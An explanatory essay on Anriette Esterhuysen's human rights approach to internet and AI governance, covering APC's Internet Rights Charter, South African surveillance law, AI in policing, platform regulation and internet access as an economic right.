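# Anriette Esterhuysen on human rights in internet and AI governance

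## Esterhuysen, the Association for Progressive Communications and the Internet Rights Charter

Anriette Esterhuysen is a South African human rights activist who has worked on internet policy for more than thirty years. She argues that international human rights law already contains the standards governments need for digital technology, and that the task is to strengthen it and apply it to new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). In her view, companies as well as states must be accountable for how they affect people's rights.

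David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, interviewed Esterhuysen in São Paulo in April 2024. She saw no need for new global rules because "the existing international human rights framework provides what we need", once people strengthen it and adapt it to emerging technology.

### From the struggle against apartheid to internet policy

Esterhuysen grew up as a white South African under apartheid and, according to her GISWatch author profile, *Anriette Esterhuysen*, was active against it from 1980. As a student she typed up stories that reporters phoned in to the *Weekly Mail*, whose lawyers had to check everything before it went to print. She told Greene that the movement understood its fight as a struggle for human rights. Human rights lawyers later drafted democratic South Africa's constitution, which she sees as in many respects a local interpretation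 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When she began working with information technology in the late 1980s, it "felt like an extension of the political work" she had done before.

So Esterhuysen came to human rights as the language of a political movement, and she has not claimed to be a lawyer. In *APC rights charter / Internet bill of rights*, a message to a mailing list, she described herself as a human rights activist and "not expert" (Esterhuysen, 2009).

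Esterhuysen ran SANGONeT from 1993 to 2000, according to her profile on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual internet policy meeting. SANGONeT was an internet service provider and training organisation for South African civil society, labour and community groups. It belonged to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups that dates from 1990 and works on internet access and rights. Esterhuysen was APC's executive director from 2000 to 2017 and still advises it on internet governance.

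APC had 52 members in 37 countries, most of them developing countries, at the end of 2008, according to its *Progress Report 2004-2008* (2009). It had a small staff and no headquarters, and its members set its priorities every five years. The positions APC published in those years are therefore not necessarily Esterhuysen's own, even though she led the organisation. APC also publishes Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), a report series on internet policy that began in 2007 with 26 country reports, mostly by civil society groups. Its 2019 edition was on AI.

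Much of APC's policy work took place around the UN. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) brought governments together in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to discuss digital technology and development. The Tunis meeting led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), according to Global Issues' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022). The IGF makes no binding decisions. It is an example of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part. In November 2019 the UN Secretary-General appointed Esterhuysen to chair the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group. APC explained at the time that the group's 50 members advise on the programme of the annual meeting. Esterhuysen chaired the group until December 2021, according to Aspen Digital's *Anriette Esterhuysen*.

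She also convenes the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG), which she and a colleague started in 2013 after a Nigerian postgraduate, Titi Akinsanmi, pointed out that Africa, unlike Europe and Latin America, had no such school. Officials, regulators, journalists, business people and activists spend five days discussing subjects that many of them would avoid at home, such as corruption or LGBTQ rights. She told Greene that officials often leave with a better idea of why activists demand media freedom, and that activists find they are in many respects freer to speak than civil servants.

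### Rights holders, duty bearers and remedies

Taking a human rights-based approach to a technology means asking whose rights it affects, who owes duties to those people, and what remedy they have if nobody meets those duties. The people who have the rights are called rights holders, and the states or other bodies that must respect, protect or fulfil those rights are called duty bearers. For example, a state respects the right to privacy by not reading people's email without lawful grounds, protects it by stopping companies from doing so, and fulfils it by setting up and funding a data protection authority.

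The approach comes from development work. UN agencies agreed on its main features in 2003. The UNDG, the UN's group of development agencies, says it aims to build the capacity of duty bearers to meet their obligations and of rights holders to claim their rights. According to the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, rights holders can demand redress when duty bearers fail to meet their obligations.

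A telecoms company may see a village with no internet connection as an unprofitable market. Under a human rights-based approach, somebody may owe the villagers a connection, provided that the duty follows from a right the law already recognises. In its Internet Rights Charter, APC tries to work out which duties of this kind apply to the internet.

### How APC wrote the Charter

Esterhuysen traced the Charter to two projects. One was a European project on internet rights that went back to 1999, when, as she remembered it, activists first realised that the internet would not remain free and open. She mentioned Echelon, a network the United States and its allies used to intercept communications. The other project began in 2001 and followed communications policy in Latin America and Africa, where access and cost mattered as much as censorship. Many governments were writing new communications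 policies at the time, and local groups needed a checklist for judging them.

APC's members and partners developed the text at workshops in Europe, Asia, Latin America and Africa in 2001 and 2002, according to the note at the end of the Charter by APC (2006). (Esterhuysen's message puts the first version in 2000 or 2001.) The November 2006 revision added internet governance questions that had come up at WSIS. Esterhuysen worked on the first draft, but according to APC's progress report, she said the Charter was written collectively, and in 2009 she named APC staff as the main authors. She also said that the staff produced both versions in a rush and "were not rights experts", though a human rights lawyer and a privacy expert gave some help with the second.

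The most important choice was whether to ask for new rights. Before and during WSIS, one part of civil society wanted the summit to recognise new "communication rights", while another thought this was risky and wanted governments to reaffirm existing rights. APC interpreted existing rights for the internet. *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (Betancourt and Esterhuysen, 2024), a submission to a UN commission on APC's behalf, credits the Charter with helping to resolve this dispute, and the compromise with producing strong human rights content in the summit's final documents. In her more modest 2009 account, Esterhuysen wrote that APC decided for tactical reasons to stay out of the conflict. The 2009 account is probably safer to rely on because it is closer to the events and claims less for APC.

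By 2009 she had also begun to doubt the choice to rely on existing rights. Ecuador's 2008 constitution had given everyone a new right, universal access to information and communication technologies, after APC and other groups lobbied for it. The Universal Declaration, she wrote, is "not that widely respected, or enforced", and under a government hostile to human rights one might get further by asking for something new. Her 2024 remark to Greene does not strictly contradict this, since a national constitution is not a set of global rules. But her preference for existing law is at least partly a judgement about tactics, and she described it that way in 2009.

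### What the Charter contains

The preamble names the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women. The last three are treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. Yet every article that APC quotes at the head of a theme comes from the Declaration, which is not a treaty.

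| Theme | Articles of the Declaration that APC quotes | One of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internet access for all | 26 (education) | Prices and taxes should put access within reach of all income groups |
| 2. Freedom of expression and association | 18, 19, 20 | People should be free to organise protests online |
| 3. Access to knowledge | 27 (culture and science) | Publicly funded research should be free to all |
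| 4. Shared learning and creation | 27 | Technical standards must be open |
| 5. Privacy, surveillance and encryption | 12 (privacy) | People may encrypt their messages |
| 6. Governance of the internet | None | No single government should dominate |
| 7. Awareness, protection and realisation of rights | None | People need recourse when someone violates their rights |

Access is the longest theme, with nine clauses covering a national backbone network, training, design for people with disabilities, equal access for women, access at work, and public access points within easy walking distance of home or workplace. Some clauses identify who has a duty to act. For example, policy-makers and regulators must ensure that access is affordable. APC also warned against assuming that all innovation is beneficial, since the internet can reinforce existing inequality. The legal support is thin, however,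 because Article 26 is about education, and a right to education does not easily extend to a right to a backbone network. APC made a better argument in its preamble, which called free communication over the internet vital to realising human rights in general. If people need the internet to exercise many of their other rights, a claim to access can follow from those rights together.

The privacy theme shows most clearly how an existing right becomes a claim about the internet. Article 12 of the Declaration protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy and correspondence, and Article 17 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes almost the same rule binding on states. Email is correspondence, and it travels through machines that belong to other people, some of whom can read or copy unencrypted messages. People who are not allowed to use encryption therefore have to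 trust strangers to respect the privacy that the law already promises. For this reason, people must have the right under clause 5.3 to use tools that encode their messages. APC printed only the article and the clause, without the reasoning that connects them.

Article 12 rules out only "arbitrary" interference, so a government can argue that a wiretap under a court order is allowed. APC's charter goes further and makes no such exception. Under clause 5.2, people should be able to communicate "free of the threat of surveillance and interception". Clause 5.1, on data protection, is much more careful. Public and private organisations must collect only the minimum of personal data, keep it no longer than they need it, let people correct mistakes, and tell them when data has been lost, stolen or abused. An official or a company could follow these rules, and a complainant could check whether they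 had.

The language of rights fits the governance theme least well. Clause 6.1 calls for "multilateral and democratic" governance with the full involvement of governments, companies, civil society and international organisations, and with no government in a pre-eminent role. That last point was disputed in 2006, when the United States still supervised the body that coordinates internet domain names. Other clauses call for open standards, a single internet that states do not break up into national ones, and net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike. These may be good design principles, but it is hard to say who holds a right to "open architecture" and against whom.

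Lisa Horner of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, a group within the IGF, raised a version of this objection in the 2009 exchange. She argued that many of the Charter's statements were principles explaining what existing rights mean online, and that more people might support the text if it did not call each of them a right. Esterhuysen answered that this would be the right approach if they only reinterpreted existing rights. She also wanted firmer legal grounding, but she worried that human rights lawyers can be "quite alienating" in their language, and she did not want the Charter to lose its popular appeal.

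The Charter has little detail on remedies. Under clause 7.1, governing bodies should inform people of their rights, and clause 7.2 calls for free public access to effective and accountable ways of dealing with violations. APC did not name a court, regulator or ombudsman, or explain whether someone wronged by a company should turn to the company or to the state. It also left out Article 8 of the Declaration, which guarantees an effective remedy before national courts and would have given this theme a firm legal basis. This is probably the Charter's most serious gap, given its human rights-based approach.

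### Influence without legal force

The Charter is a statement by civil society groups and is not legally binding. States cannot ratify it, and no court has to apply it. Redeker, in *Towards a European Constitution*, counts it among the comprehensive declarations of internet rights that various groups began to publish around the time of WSIS. Scholars of such declarations mostly defend them on grounds other than legal force. Celeste (2023), in *Internet Bills of Rights*, argues that because the texts are not binding, their promoters can experiment with legal solutions, and that people outside politics and business can join in. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, treats them as largely tools of advocacy that have sometimes affected policy. One of Yilma's examples is the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, which APC helped to develop and which the African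 Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights noted in a 2016 resolution.

Evidence that the Charter was used comes mainly from APC and its members. Esterhuysen counted 22 or 23 translations by 2009. In Pakistan the group Bytes For All translated it into Urdu, and its representative Shahzad Ahmad told APC that the translation, together with a new policy monitoring network, had "seeded a national debate". A member in the Philippines took its agenda for communications advocacy from the Charter, and one in Australia measured its activities against it. These are reports by APC's members in APC's own publication, and they are better evidence that activists found the Charter useful than that any government changed policy because of it. The Charter may also have influenced the campaign in Ecuador. Valeria Betancourt, who lobbied there for APC, described the internet that campaigners wanted as "open,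 affordable and accessible to all", a phrase that appears word for word in the Charter's opening sentence. However, many other groups campaigned for the same constitutional clause, so one cannot say how much the Charter contributed.

Its influence on a later charter is much easier to document. After the Tunis summit, two groups formed within the IGF, one to write a bill of rights for the internet and the other to draw up principles for governing it. They merged in early 2009 as the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, which began by reviewing APC's Charter with APC and ended up writing a longer document of its own. The coalition's first full draft, the *Charter of Human Rights and Principles on the Internet* (2010), thanks APC for providing its Charter "as a basis for the work" and acknowledges that some articles come wholly or partly from it.

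The coalition borrowed some of APC's wording. Its clause on gender equality repeats APC's almost phrase for phrase, including women's access "to learn about, define, access, use and shape" the internet. Its list of public access points (telecentres, libraries, community centres, clinics and schools) is also the same as APC's.

This time human rights experts commented on the text, and two members of the coalition, Wolfgang Benedek and Meryem Marzouki, drafted the final edit. Where APC had asked for freedom from surveillance, the coalition asked for freedom from "arbitrary" surveillance, which limited the claim to what the existing right covers. Its draft let states restrict internet access only when the restriction was necessary, based in law and proportionate to the threat. The coalition also put governance and remedies, the two themes for which APC had quoted no article, under headings that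 follow subjects in the Declaration, such as participation in public affairs and the right to a legal remedy. The draft had much of the legal grounding that Esterhuysen had asked for in 2009, but at 21 sections it was no longer the short checklist that local groups had translated. The coalition found the charter too long and legally complex for campaigning, and condensed it into ten principles in 2011.

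By the seventh edition of *The Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet* (2019), the Internet Rights & Principles Coalition acknowledged APC only as an inspiration. It had also separated rights from principles, much as Horner had suggested, and derived the right to internet access from the other rights that people need the internet to exercise. The coalition reports on the Internet Governance Forum's site that its charter informed the Council of Europe's guide to human rights for internet users. If so, APC's text indirectly influenced an intergovernmental document, though that document is also not binding.

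The 2019 edition is less consistent about companies. APC had addressed some of its demands to both public and private bodies without distinguishing between their duties. The coalition's introduction refers to a growing recognition that the private sector has obligations under human rights law, but a few pages later the coalition describes companies' responsibilities as social norms that become legal obligations only where national law makes them so.

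## Surveillance, speech and the duties of states and platforms

Esterhuysen wants human rights standards to apply to companies because she thinks companies can restrict people's freedom much as governments do. In a 2015 Internet Hall of Fame interview, *Esterhuysen On Human Rights and Internet-freedom Movements*, she said that governments were trying to control the public space people need for talking about politics or gender, and that private businesses were too. Her example was Internet.org, a Facebook project that would, as she described it, give people access to the internet only through Facebook. She called this an unacceptable "encroachment on the possibilities of the Internet".

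One legal objection is that human rights treaties bind states, not companies. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights partly address this. Under them, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have a remedy. The state's duty is legally stronger because treaties already require it. No treaty requires companies to meet their responsibility, and no international court enforces it.

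Dube (2025), in *Regulation of Digital Surveillance and the Impact on Civil Society in Africa*, notes that the right to privacy in South Africa's constitution covers intrusions by private bodies as well as by the state. South Africans may therefore have a claim against a company under national law that they would not have under any treaty.

### The three-part test and mass surveillance

When the Internet Hall of Fame asked Esterhuysen whether people would have to live with more online surveillance to be secure, she did not accept the trade-off. Strong privacy "actually makes us more secure", she said, and the police needed "targeted surveillance and smarter protocols" rather than ever-broader surveillance. She wanted data-retention rules to change worldwide and did not think countries could be divided into good and bad, since even in South Africa politicians seized people's computers for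 no good reason. Her support for targeted surveillance is milder than the position of APC's Charter, which made no exception for surveillance under a warrant.

Under human rights law, surveillance must pass a three-part test. A restriction on a right must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and proportionate if its benefit justifies the harm to the right.

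Suppose the police want to read the messages of a named man they suspect of running a kidnapping ring. A published law allows this only for certain crimes and with a judge's approval. Stopping kidnappings is a legitimate aim. The police must then persuade the judge that they cannot get the evidence less intrusively, for example from witnesses or bank records, and the warrant covers one person for a few months. The judge has a specific case to check and could still reject it if, say, the suspicion were mere gossip.

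Now suppose a law requires phone companies to store, for two years, a record of whom every customer contacted, when and from where. If the law is public and precise, it meets the first requirement, and its aim may be the same. It is harder to show that the law is necessary and proportionate. Almost none of these customers are suspects, so nobody can give a reason for keeping any particular person's records. The police could instead order a company to preserve someone's records once they suspect that person, which would be less intrusive.

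The police can reasonably object that such an order cannot recover what the company deleted before the suspicion arose. Whether that justifies recording everyone's contacts depends on how often old records help solve serious crimes and on who else has access to them. The test does not settle this by itself, but it puts the burden of proof on the government. Esterhuysen thinks police agencies that act arbitrarily are also less effective, though she gave no evidence for this in the interview. If she is right, mass retention is probably unnecessary as well as intrusive.

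The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights takes a stricter position. According to MISA Zimbabwe's *ACHPR raises concern over mass surveillance* (2024), the Commission reminded governments in late 2023 that its declaration on free expression allows only targeted surveillance. This is very close to what Esterhuysen said in 2015. However, the declaration is not a treaty, and the Commission issued the reminder because it was worried that governments were ignoring such standards.

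### South Africa's interception law since 2021

In South Africa, state agencies need permission from a designated judge to intercept communications, under a 2002 law known as RICA. The amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism challenged this law together with Stephen Sole, a journalist whom the state had put under surveillance. They won in February 2021. According to the media summary of the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Case CCT278/19 & CCT279/19* (2021), the judges accepted that the state needs surveillance to fight serious crime, but asked whether RICA did enough to prevent unnecessary intrusions. They found five defects:

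- The state never had to tell people that it had spied on them, even afterwards.
- The justice minister could appoint and reappoint the designated judge at will.
- The designated judge heard only the state's side.
- There were no adequate rules on storing, sharing and destroying intercepted material.
- Lawyers and journalists had no special protection.

The finding about notification matters most for remedies, which APC's Charter covered in so little detail. The Court reasoned that people who never learn about an unlawful interception cannot go to court over it. It held that the state should normally tell people they were intercepted once doing so no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance.

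The Court also declared bulk surveillance unlawful because no law authorised it. The practice meant collecting all voice and data traffic that entered or left the country and monitoring it for search terms, according to amaBhungane's *amaB wins battle against spying abuse as ConCourt declares bulk surveillance unlawful* (2021). Privacy International's *Q&A South African Constitutional Court amaBhungane case* explains that the authorities must state such practices explicitly in law, so that people can consider and debate them. Bulk surveillance therefore failed the first part of the test. The ruling did not depend on whether bulk surveillance could ever be necessary or proportionate, so Parliament could still authorise the practice in a new law.

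Parliament passed the *General Intelligence Laws Amendment Act, 2024* (Government Gazette, 2025), and the President assented to it in March 2025. It lets the National Communications Centre intercept foreign signals in bulk if a retired judge approves. The judge must consider international law, including the Universal Declaration, and the Centre must give reasons and say how long it wants the permission to last.

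These are real safeguards, but the President chooses the judge "after consultation with the Chief Justice". The Press Council of South Africa's *General Intelligence Law Amendment Act adopted; still 'deeply flawed'* (2025) argues that consultation protects the judge's independence only if the Chief Justice has to agree to the appointment. On an ordinary reading, the Act does not require that agreement. The Act also leaves the handling of intercepted data to rules that have yet to be written, although the lack of such rules was one of the defects the Court had found in RICA. As of March 2026 the Act had not come into force, according to LawLibrary's page for the *General Intelligence Laws Amendment Act, 2024* (2025).

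Efforts to fix RICA have gone badly. The Court had given Parliament three years, until February 2024. Parliament passed an amendment bill in December 2023, but the President did not consider it until October 2024 and sent it back because he doubted that it dealt adequately with the defects. By then the deadline had passed and nobody could appoint a designated judge, so the President had to ask the Court for help. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Case CCT 278/19* (2025), decided in July, lets the Chief Justice nominate three designated judges, whom the minister must appoint, until a new law is in place. This arrangement gives the judiciary more say than Parliament gave it over bulk interception. Acts Online's *Legislative Delay for Protection of State Information and RICA Amendment Bills* (2025) reported at the end of the year that the responsible committee had not formally deliberated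 on the bill since March.

South Africa is therefore good evidence that courts can use the right to privacy against a government's surveillance, but much weaker evidence that governments will then act on the ruling. The ruling's reasoning may still be useful elsewhere. Ilori and Killander (2025), in *Special Focus*, introduce an article by Saki that uses it to test Zimbabwe's Interception of Communications Act, which has similar wording.

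### AI in policing

AI makes mass surveillance easier, because software can search recordings that no police force has enough officers to watch. APC took this up in December 2019, in a submission to the UN's independent expert on racism. Esterhuysen no longer ran APC by then, and the submission is APC's collective work. It draws heavily on GISWatch's 2019 edition, so the two don't count as separate evidence. On policing, APC (2019) relied mainly on that edition's chapter *AI policing of people, streets and speech*, by Luis Fernando García Muñoz of the digital rights group R3D.

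García Muñoz describes predictive policing as the use of AI to predict which areas are prone to crime, or which people are likely to commit crimes or be victims of them. The software uses criminal records, crime statistics, demographic data and sometimes social media, and the police use its output to decide, for example, where to send officers. He objects that much of this data is biased, while people treat the predictions as neutral. This bias could reinforce itself. If the police have mostly searched people in one neighbourhood, they will have recorded most of their drug offences there, so the software will predict more crime there, and the police will return and record more. García Muñoz adds that police forces often introduce these systems without transparency or outside oversight, so mistakes are hard to find and correct.

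APC added examples from other GISWatch authors. Paz Peña and Joana Varon found such systems in use or planned in six Latin American countries, where critics linked them to police abuse in poorer neighbourhoods. APC also included a more favourable example from Thailand, where labour inspectors and other frontline workers used a system called Apprise to identify possible victims of forced labour. APC therefore did not oppose every predictive use of AI, but it wanted human rights impact assessments before deployment, including a check on whether a system is lawful, and a commitment from companies to the UN Guiding Principles.

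The GISWatch chapter is more detailed on facial recognition, though some of its figures need careful interpretation. According to one British investigation it cites, more than 90% of the matches at certain events were wrong. That can happen even with fairly accurate software. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, of whom ten are wanted, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will flag about 100 innocent people and at most ten wanted ones, so about nine in ten matches will be wrong. García Muñoz also cites a study with error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and up to 34% for darker-skinned women. That study tested how well software identified people's gender, which is a different task from recognising a wanted person. All these figures date from 2019 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the technology's accuracy now.

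His other arguments do not depend on error rates. In many places no specific law determines whose faces the police may put in the database, and Maricopa County in Arizona included every driver's licence photo and mug shot from Honduras. People cannot change their faces after a data breach the way they can change a password, which supports Esterhuysen's point that privacy is a form of security. Accurate software also makes it easier to identify everyone at a protest. If campaigners base their case on bias and error, better software may remove their objections while the threat to privacy grows.

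More recent evidence suggests that AI surveillance has spread faster in Africa than the safeguards. Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, counts at least 14 African states that use smart policing or "safe city" systems, and finds that governments often buy them while telling the public little. Uganda paid Huawei US$126 million for a facial recognition system. Mutuma also repeats reports that Huawei technicians helped officials in Uganda and Zambia intercept political opponents' messages, though this can be done without AI. Most of the country examples date from 2019 to 2022, so the number of states may well be higher today.

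Mutuma and García Muñoz disagree about the technology itself. Mutuma considers it value neutral and thinks data on crime patterns or reoffending could make criminal justice decisions fairer and more objective, despite the biases. García Muñoz thinks the appearance of objectivity is part of the danger. Both want legal safeguards, but García Muñoz wants them in place before police go on deploying such systems so quickly, while Mutuma thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks if governments address the concerns.

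Private companies also run surveillance systems. In South Africa, the company Vumacam had more than 6,600 cameras in affluent areas, according to a 2022 article that Dube cites. Such networks use AI to read number plates and are often linked to both private security firms and government agencies. A law that covered only recording by the police would not apply to these networks.

### Esterhuysen's argument about platforms

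Esterhuysen is more sympathetic to social media companies than one might expect. She told Greene in 2024 that their net effect is probably more freedom of expression, despite inconsistent moderation. Her argument about hate speech on their platforms goes roughly as follows:

1. Social media amplifies hate but does not create the impulse to hate. In South Africa she puts xenophobia down mainly to poverty, unemployment and a lack of housing and security.
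2. Removing hateful posts therefore treats a symptom. It may also hide a warning, because online hate is "a canary in a coal mine" for violence offline.
3. Platforms are at fault for making money from the amplification.
4. Governments should therefore regulate markets and online advertising, and outsiders should have access to data on what happens inside the platforms.
5. Governments should not try to solve the problem by controlling content, since states easily turn such powers against political speech. They should restrict speech that incites violence. People should challenge other hateful speech, but nobody should censor it.

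She applies the same reasoning to "information integrity", the official term for efforts to keep public information reliable. She would rather governments spent the money for these efforts on independent media and journalism. She thinks people who deliberately spread falsehoods should be accountable, but that governments should restrict speech only because it is illegal or incites people, not to protect information integrity. However, she also said that "perhaps some form of content regulation" has a place.

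The link between profit and amplification is plausible. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to promote whatever holds their attention, including posts that make them angry. In slides for Esterhuysen's school, AfriSIG, Berger (2023) presented a UNESCO-commissioned review of more than 800 sources and listed the competition for attention and automated advertising among the causes of lies and hate online. The Communication Initiative gives both causes and four others, including outside manipulators and the companies' spending priorities. Esterhuysen is probably right that the business model matters, but calling it "the root" of the problem seems too strong, because a government that pays people to post propaganda would still do so on a platform without advertisements.

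She did not explain what market regulation would involve. ARTICLE 19's *Watching the watchmen* (2021) makes one concrete proposal, to require large platforms to separate hosting from curation and work with other services. One company would store people's posts, and users could choose a different company to select which posts they see. This would reduce the influence of any single business model without requiring a government to rule on individual posts, though some users might well choose a feed full of hate.

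The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a different approach. It requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems cause, and to be transparent about it, or face large penalties. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Principles for Digital Platforms Regulation* (2025) recommends this model for Australia. It provides some of the scrutiny Esterhuysen asks for, but the GISWatch chapter warns that platforms under threat of sanctions tend to remove too much. They increasingly leave the job to AI, which in 2019 was poor at judging context and unfamiliar languages. Today's models are much better at language, but the threat of fines still gives platforms a reason to remove anything doubtful.

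Her distrust of state control has good support in Africa. Berger reported a perspective from the global South that state-led regulation can harm human rights even more than platforms do on their own. In *Intermediaries as co-regulators* (2025), Mukena asks whether the European model could work in Africa and notes that most attempts to regulate online content there have come from individual states. Tanzania's government banned the platform X, but the High Court struck down the ban, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Tanzania High Court strikes down X ban* (2026).

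### The targets of hateful speech

The harder objection is that some people would have to bear the effects of the speech she would leave online. Chatham House, a British research institute, observes that platforms and governments routinely put freedom of expression ahead of other rights, and Esterhuysen's position is open to the same criticism. She concedes part of the point. She told Greene that hate speech can silence people in a conflict, and that platforms restrict free expression when they fail to restrict hate consistently. If so, removing hate speech may sometimes increase freedom of expression overall.

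She replied that people should answer hateful speech with more speech, that victims need "recourse and remedy", and that governments should deal with the causes offline through education, community building and better living conditions. The offline measures are persuasive as long-term policy, but they do little for someone receiving abuse today. Counter-speech works only if people with an audience take part, and the targets may already have left. She did not say what remedy a victim could get for speech that is legal and stays online. The canary's warning may be useful to society, but the people under attack suffer for it.

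Her diagnosis suggests a compromise that she did not spell out. If the fault is amplification for profit, a platform could leave a hateful post up but stop recommending it or selling advertisements beside it. Fewer people would see the attack on its targets, and the author would not be censored. The platform would have to make this choice itself or follow a general rule about recommendations, because a government that could order platforms to bury particular posts would have much the same power as a censor.

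Esterhuysen considers South Africa's hate speech laws necessary and thinks they work "relatively well" because the constitution strongly protects free expression. They seem to work in the sense that the state has not used them to silence its critics. The country also has softer measures, such as a social media charter from its Human Rights Commission. But during the 2024 election campaign she was terrified to hear on the radio how political parties used xenophobic slogans, and she said that politicians still get away with inciting hate despite these measures.

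South African law also sets a lower threshold for restricting speech than she does. The constitution does not protect incitement of imminent violence, or advocacy of hatred based on race, ethnicity, gender or religion that incites harm. Harm is broader than violence. If South Africa can restrict speech on this broader ground without much abuse, a country with strong courts and a strong constitution may not need a threshold as high as hers. Her rule makes more sense for countries without those protections, where the government could use a vague word like "harm" to restrict almost any criticism of itself.

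## Internet access, gender and economic inequality as human rights questions

Human rights questions about surveillance and censorship mostly concern what governments and companies must not do. Esterhuysen thinks internet activists have concentrated too much on this side of human rights. In the opening article of *Global Information Society Watch 2016* (GISWatch), which APC published with Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), she wrote that the debate was almost entirely about civil liberties and security and left out many of the issues that mattered to people in developing countries.

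She had made part of this argument much earlier. Esterhuysen (2004) addressed *What Does the "Information Society" Mean for Social Justice and Civil Society?* to an academic audience. In an article for Alliance magazine after the first WSIS meeting, she wrote that the term "information society" tends to gloss over fundamental inequalities. She thought the summit's main achievement was to make digital technology a matter of social policy. She also noticed that groups working on development were mostly in the global South, while groups working on privacy and civil liberties were mostly in the North, and she described almost the same split twelve years later.

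### Two kinds of rights

Civil and political rights include free expression, privacy and a fair trial. Economic, social and cultural rights include education, health, work, food and a share in scientific progress. Esterhuysen explains that the UN put the two groups in separate treaties because governments could not agree on how important or enforceable the second group was.

The main legal difference is how quickly a state has to act. Under Article 2 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a state must use "the maximum of its available resources" to realise these rights over time. In APC's *Key considerations*, a chapter of the same GISWatch edition, Alan Finlay and Deborah Brown point out that Malawi may not be able to provide housing as quickly as Denmark can. But even poor states must meet some obligations immediately, such as providing free primary education and access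 to essential medicines, and they must not let existing protection deteriorate without a strong justification.

Finlay and Brown, like APC's Charter, base the case for access on the other rights people use the internet to exercise, but they do not think access is itself a human right. Lea Shaver, a law professor who wrote the edition's preface, thinks the reports make a persuasive case that it is. Finlay and Brown's argument is easier to defend, since neither treaty mentions the internet. It also gives some idea of how much access is enough, because a connection too slow for a lesson does little for the right to education.

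Esterhuysen warned readers not to confuse this approach with using technology for development. The difference matters when a project fails. Finlay and Brown mention school computer programmes that made education worse because teachers lacked proper training, thieves stole the equipment and nobody provided technical support. In a development programme, that is a disappointing result, but if the state has a duty to educate these children, their parents can demand that it fix the problem.

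She had two other reasons. The first was that activists who understand free expression only as freedom from government interference tend to want governments to stay away from the internet, which in practice leaves it to the market. She wanted states to protect it as a public means of sharing knowledge. The second was that many developing-country governments saw "internet freedom" as part of American foreign and trade policy. Of the 30 members of the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments, 20 were European or North American. At an APC workshop that the IGF (2016) transcribed, she said that developing-country governments felt criticised over civil and political rights and so stayed out of the discussion.

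One risk of the political argument is that a government that censors its critics may talk about schools instead of censorship, and use the phrase "available resources" to excuse delay. Esterhuysen rejects trading some rights for others in principle, since she regards all human rights as indivisible, but activists would still have to stop governments from doing it.

### When a clinic moves online

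Suppose a district health service closes its walk-in desk and takes bookings only through an app, in a place where a gigabyte of data costs a day's wages. A woman who can't afford the data might be able to argue that the change discriminates against the poor. But she has no complaint about privacy or free expression, because the app keeps medical records secure and nobody censors or spies on anyone.

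She has a more direct case under the right to health, which would not require her to prove that she has a right to the internet. She could see a nurse last year and cannot now, so the state has moved backwards. UN guidance that Finlay and Brown quote would require the state to show that it had considered all the options, assessed the impact and made full use of its resources. If the desk was cheap to run, the state would probably fail this test. It could then reopen the desk, pay for the data the app uses, or provide a free connection nearby.

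Her case would be weaker if the district had never had a clinic, because the state could reply that it was still working towards one. This seriously limits the argument for internet access, since many people who are offline have never had it.

In IGF's *The Internet and ESCRs* (2016), a speaker presenting GISWatch's report on Chile describes a plan to deliver health care remotely. Many primary care units had a poor internet connection or none, and the health regulations were probably about 70 years old. When the researchers considered the plan in terms of the right to health, they came back to the problem of basic internet access.

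### Women's access and the causes offline

In her 2015 interview with the Internet Hall of Fame, Esterhuysen called the internet "a very empowering tool" for people with restricted and marginalised lives. But she said the online world is inseparable from the offline one, where patriarchy and violence against women continue. Her example was girls who do not want to study science or engineering, in the richest countries as well as poorer ones. She attributed this to the way they grow up, not to the internet. She also looks for the main causes of hate speech offline.

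Her earlier work fits this view. In 1998, while running SANGONeT, she helped found Women'sNet, a joint project with South Africa's Commission on Gender Equality. Women'sNet covered violence against women, HIV/AIDS and elections as well as women's access to technology. Before the 1999 election, it set up an online space where women could discuss strategy.

Research from South Africa gives her some support. Chenai Chair of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, told the IGF session about a 2013 study in the Western Cape. Cost was a major barrier, and more women than men were offline, mainly because they did not know how to use the internet or lacked the means. Women who were online used it more than men did to look for health and education services. But when asked how they would use unlimited access, more men than women mentioned purposes connected with these rights. Chair concluded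 that women would still be left behind. The study covered only one province more than ten years ago, and people are not very good at predicting their own behaviour, but it suggests that lower prices alone would not close the gap.

If the causes lie in how people bring up girls, it is less obvious who has a duty to address them. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, which APC's Charter names in its preamble, gives that duty to states. Article 5 requires them to work on changing social and cultural patterns that rest on stereotyped roles for men and women, though it would be hard to prove in court that a particular government had not done enough.

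Automated decisions can also carry offline inequality into public services. In GISWatch's 2016 report on Poland, Jędrzej Niklas described how job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Each answer in an interview earned a score, and the total determined what help the person could get. Neither the unemployed nor the staff could see how the scoring worked, and people could not change their profile. Single mothers and disabled people were among those who lost help. Such profiling affects the right to work as well as privacy, and a rule that only protected data security would not have helped these people.

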